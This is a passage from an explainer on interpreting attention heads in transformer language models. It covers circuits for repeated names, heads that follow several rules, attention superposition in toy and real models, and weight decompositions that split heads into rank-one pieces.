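| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The isolated circuit does better than the full model because researchers isolate it by replacing everything outside it with average outputs. This cuts the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads, so the circuit detects only that "John" is repeated. Four later heads (L3H0, L5H5, L5H9 and L8H6) treat the two repeated names about equally in the full model but favour "John" in the isolated circuit.

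The previous-token heads L4H11 and L2H2 attended almost the same way in the full model and in the isolated circuit. When Nainani and colleagues searched the whole model for heads that matter in the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the added names. This supports treating heads as units, though only for sentences of one kind.

At the word after a name, L2H2 also attends back to the name much more if that name came first in the sentence, a pattern its label doesn't cover. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the head's attention depends on the order of the names. But in all the templates they list, "and" follows the first name and a verb follows the second, so the head may be responding to "and" instead.

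### A head with three rules

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows how a head behaves across a broad sample of text. They used it on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied only for its part in measuring the width of a line. This is the head that joins the two parts of a year, and it turned out to do three things:

| Current token | Attends to | Example |
|---|---|---|
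| last three digits of a year | "1" | "776" to "1" in 1776 |
| later piece of a word | earlier piece | "ability" to "interpret" |
| line break | previous line break | end of one line to end of the line before |

These account for most of what the head does in the examples they examined. A head has room for several rules because its QK circuit can be a sum of matrices that respond to different directions:

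$$W_{QK} = W_{\text{years}} + W_{\text{words}} + W_{\text{lines}}$$

If the query at "776" has almost no component in the directions that the second and third matrices read, only the first affects the score. The OV circuit can likewise write three kinds of output in three sets of directions, so later layers can distinguish them. A feed-forward neuron can't do this, because it always writes the same vector. If it responds to three unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to determine which one occurred.

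One could join the three rules with "or" and call the result a single rule. Whether the head implements them as one depends on its queries, keys and outputs, since tokens that look different to a reader may produce similar vectors. Luger and colleagues took the token pairs with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses. They haven't run a more direct test, which would be to construct three heads with one behaviour each and check that together these reproduce the original head.

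A head's rule can also be more general than it first appears. Kamath and colleagues had studied another head of the same model on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text are multiple-choice questions, and its vectors form one continuous cloud. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix moves them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore suspect a single, more general rule, roughly "attend to the content that the model is about to repeat", but they have no description of it precise enough to test on every example.

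A third head follows a well-tested rule that covers only part of its behaviour. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The weights explain this preference, because a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly unrelated to the keys of other cities (+0.01). But in ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples have no odd one out, and some don't involve places.

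Even examples that fit a rule can be hard to recognise. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") puts 87% of its attention on an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied Zambian features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", that attention fell to 8%. The rule has to be stated over features rather than tokens to cover this case.

### How two heads can share three rules

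Suppose a one-layer model has to complete "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps". One head can't keep these apart, because its OV circuit has access only to "keep". Three heads could take one phrase each, but two are enough. Let head 1 add 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to "bay", and let head 2 add 2 to "bay" and 3 to "wraps":

| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
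|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | head 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| at | both | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| under | head 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The right word has the highest logit in every row, but neither head contains the rule for "keep … at bay". Someone examining only head 1 would conclude that it makes "mind" the most likely word after both "in" and "at". Removing head 2 would seem to confirm this, because the model would then complete "keep … at" with "mind".

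Researchers call it attention superposition when a layer stores more rules than it has heads by spreading each rule over several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports it in small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain three-token patterns appeared more often than chance. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic called the result preliminary and advised caution about studying heads in isolation.

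Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a second experiment, in which a model was trained to mix five artificial heads into two. The five formed a regular geometric pattern within the two, much as features do when they outnumber a network's dimensions. This happened mainly when the OV circuits had few non-zero entries. The model was given the five attention patterns and only had to learn the mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop such heads by itself.

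The importance of these toy models is also disputed. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up post, studied a related task. After a reader pointed out a simpler solution, a co-author wrote in the comments that the work seemed much less impressive in retrospect, though some of the behaviour was still interesting.

### Evidence from language models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for rules spread over several heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for one attention layer, made of 100,000 learned features. Each feature reads a direction at one position and writes a direction at another, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns to carry information between them. They also trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head. At the same error, this version usually needed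 two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues describe this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. A feature that can mix several patterns has more freedom to fit the data, so some of the improvement could have occurred even if every rule had its own head. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, so the head may be close to the right unit for induction.

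Rules may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It reached the same error as two separate autoencoders with about half as many active features. The two layers therefore carry related information, although this alone doesn't show that their heads attend by the same rule.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of narrow heads. Each one reads a single direction $w_v$ and writes a single direction, so one number describes its output at a position:

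$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot w_v)$$

These heads were trained to reproduce the original layer's output, with only the largest values of $z_i$ kept at each position. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 narrow heads replaced the original 12, with 64 active at a time. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replaced the original 32, with 128 active at a time.

About a quarter of the narrow heads correspond to a combination of several original heads. For example, one narrow head performs induction only for the word "you". Two original heads in layer 5, which both perform induction more generally, contribute to it almost equally.

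Other narrow heads respond when the previous token is "can" or "could", or when it is "make". A full previous-token head can copy any token, but a narrow head writes only one direction, so a replacement layer needs many narrow heads to implement the same rule. Luger and colleagues object that all methods with one-directional outputs split copying into many pieces this way, even where a single description would be better. The number of narrow heads is therefore a poor estimate of the number of rules.

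The replacement has other limits. Giving each narrow head a smaller QK circuit hurt performance, so He and colleagues made groups of heads share a circuit. In Pythia, each layer has only 96 QK circuits for its 6,000 narrow heads, and some heads that share a circuit have no obvious connection to each other. Most of the narrow heads are inactive. He and colleagues also failed to find pairs in which one narrow head supplies the keys or queries of another, as a previous-token head does for an induction head.

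As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a large language model. They would count a behaviour as a case if it were hard to interpret in any single head but clear from several heads together. The "you" example doesn't quite qualify because both of the original heads already make sense as induction heads.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the model's own weights instead of training a replacement layer. The method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece measures how far the residual stream points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to its output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns.

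Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so the training has to favour useful ones. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training minimises the number of pieces that matter, while requiring the model's output to stay the same when the others are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Half of this test uses random combinations, and the other half searches for the combination that changes the output most.

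The words "in any combination" rule out the common error of overlooking pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both could seem unimportant in a test that removed all unneeded pieces at once. Testing every combination includes removing each piece alone, which changes the logit by 5, so both count as important.

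In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed nearly constant. With transcoders, which replace feed-forward layers with learned features, the number of features in use grew with the number available. This suggests that the pieces reflect something about the model and not just the size of the decomposition.

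### A score for every pair of pieces

The query matrices of all heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a piece can belong to several heads at once. For head $h$, write

$$W_Q^h \approx \sum_m r_m^{\top}\, u_m^h, \qquad W_K^h \approx \sum_n \tilde r_n^{\top}\, \tilde u_n^h$$

Query piece $m$ reads the direction $r_m$ for every head but adds a different vector $u_m^h$ to each head's query. The key pieces, marked with a tilde, work the same way. With $R_{j-i}$ for the RoPE rotation between positions $i$ and $j$, the attention score becomes

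$$s_{ij}^h \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{m,n} (x_i \cdot r_m)\,\big[u_m^h\, R_{j-i}\, (\tilde u_n^h)^{\top}\big]\,(x_j \cdot \tilde r_n)$$

Each term multiplies the strength of a query piece, the strength of a key piece and a bracket that depends on the head and the distance. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 3, and the bracket, including the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is 0.5 one step back and −0.1 thirty steps back. The pair then adds 3 to the score of the previous position and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the position thirty steps back. Because the bracket varies with distance, a pair can implement a positional rule even if each piece has the same strength on every token.

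### Recent tokens in several heads

Layer 1 of this model, counting from zero, has six heads. On average, head L1H1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so the usual test would label it a previous-token head. Most of the other heads in the layer also put some attention on that token.

Query piece 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens, and key piece 329 on 99.8%. In L1H1 and other heads, their shared term is large at short distances and weak or negative further back. These pieces resemble the constant query and key that a RoPE head needs to attend by position.

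Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer's query pieces one at a time. Removing query piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece barely changed the averages. Piece 316 also takes part in other rules, so this test alone doesn't isolate the effect of its pairing with 329. But removing only the term for 316 and 329 from the score had the same effect on individual prompts.

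Someone who removed only L1H1 would leave this mechanism working in the other heads and could underestimate how much the model depends on recent tokens. But a constant query and key carry no information about the text, so the heads share less than it might seem. Each head still has its own bracket, which determines how its attention falls off with distance. The method also favors merging heads, because it counts a piece that serves six heads as one piece rather than six.

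The heads appear to copy different things from the recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that each head's OV circuit reads, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The overlap between heads was close to chance or slightly below it. For the directions the heads write, the overlap was close to chance or slightly above it. One matching rule may therefore have several value variables, one for each head, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence weak. Chance-level overlap doesn't show that training favored dividing the work between heads.

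In an example from layer 3, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One path carries information related to "female" from "princess" to "lost", where an output piece raises the logit of "her". Removing this output piece changes the top prediction to "his". The query and key pieces on the path are important on almost every token, so the path uses general attention to the previous token to move a specific value.

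### Rules that need the right words

L1H1 has more than one rule too. Query piece 316 also interacts with key piece 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common linking words. This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, L1H0 and L1H5 attend to closer ones, and L1H1 mostly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. The query piece is nearly always active, so whether this rule applies depends on the tokens on the key side.

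A third rule has conditions on both the query and the key. Query piece 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", and key piece 218 responds to "it". Together they make a linking verb attend to an earlier "it", mainly in L1H3 and less strongly in L1H5. A related key piece responds most strongly to "there", and also to "here" and "it".

The query piece is also strongly active on "is" in "she is", but removing it there usually doesn't change the output, because no matching key is present. The rule is more accurately described as "attend from a linking verb to an earlier 'it'" than as "find the subject of the verb", because the verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

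### How far the pieces can replace heads

These findings come from one small model, and the decomposition is still imperfect. The original model's loss is 2.71, and it rises to 2.72 with all the pieces but without the remainder. With only the pieces that matter at each token, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, a loss the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. These pieces therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

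The claim that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination also has limits. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination, the model's predictions differed from the original predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats. After 160 steps, the difference was 25 nats, meaning the predictions had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim that their decomposition is robust to longer searches.

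The weaker tests that researchers often use can be much more misleading. For the sentence about the princess, six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a damaging combination of the remaining pieces to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A selection that had to withstand such combinations contained 150 pieces. The six had done well partly because the pieces that promote other words were switched off, much as the isolated circuit for names did better without the paths from the repeated "Mary".

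Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for a layer that spreads its computations over its heads and has more computations than heads. Attention to recent tokens in layer 1 is distributed over several heads, but they don't claim that the layer has more computations than heads. Their result is therefore compatible with Luger and colleagues' view that nobody has confirmed attention superposition in a large model. L1H1 is also still recognisable as a previous-token head, although it does other things too and the other heads do some of the same work.

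To get a rule from a piece, people or language models still have to work out what activates it. The automatic labels missed that two query pieces respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text. In a test where a language model had to pick out the example that didn't belong, the pieces scored about as well as transcoder features after Bushnaq and colleagues excluded cases where a piece mattered only slightly.

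Smaller units may not be enough to describe every rule. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention rules need many dimensions even when isolated from everything else, and that their answer-selection head may implement one of these rules. An induction head likewise has to compare the current token with previous tokens that could be any in the vocabulary. Its rule fits in one sentence, but describing its weights one direction at a time would take a long list.
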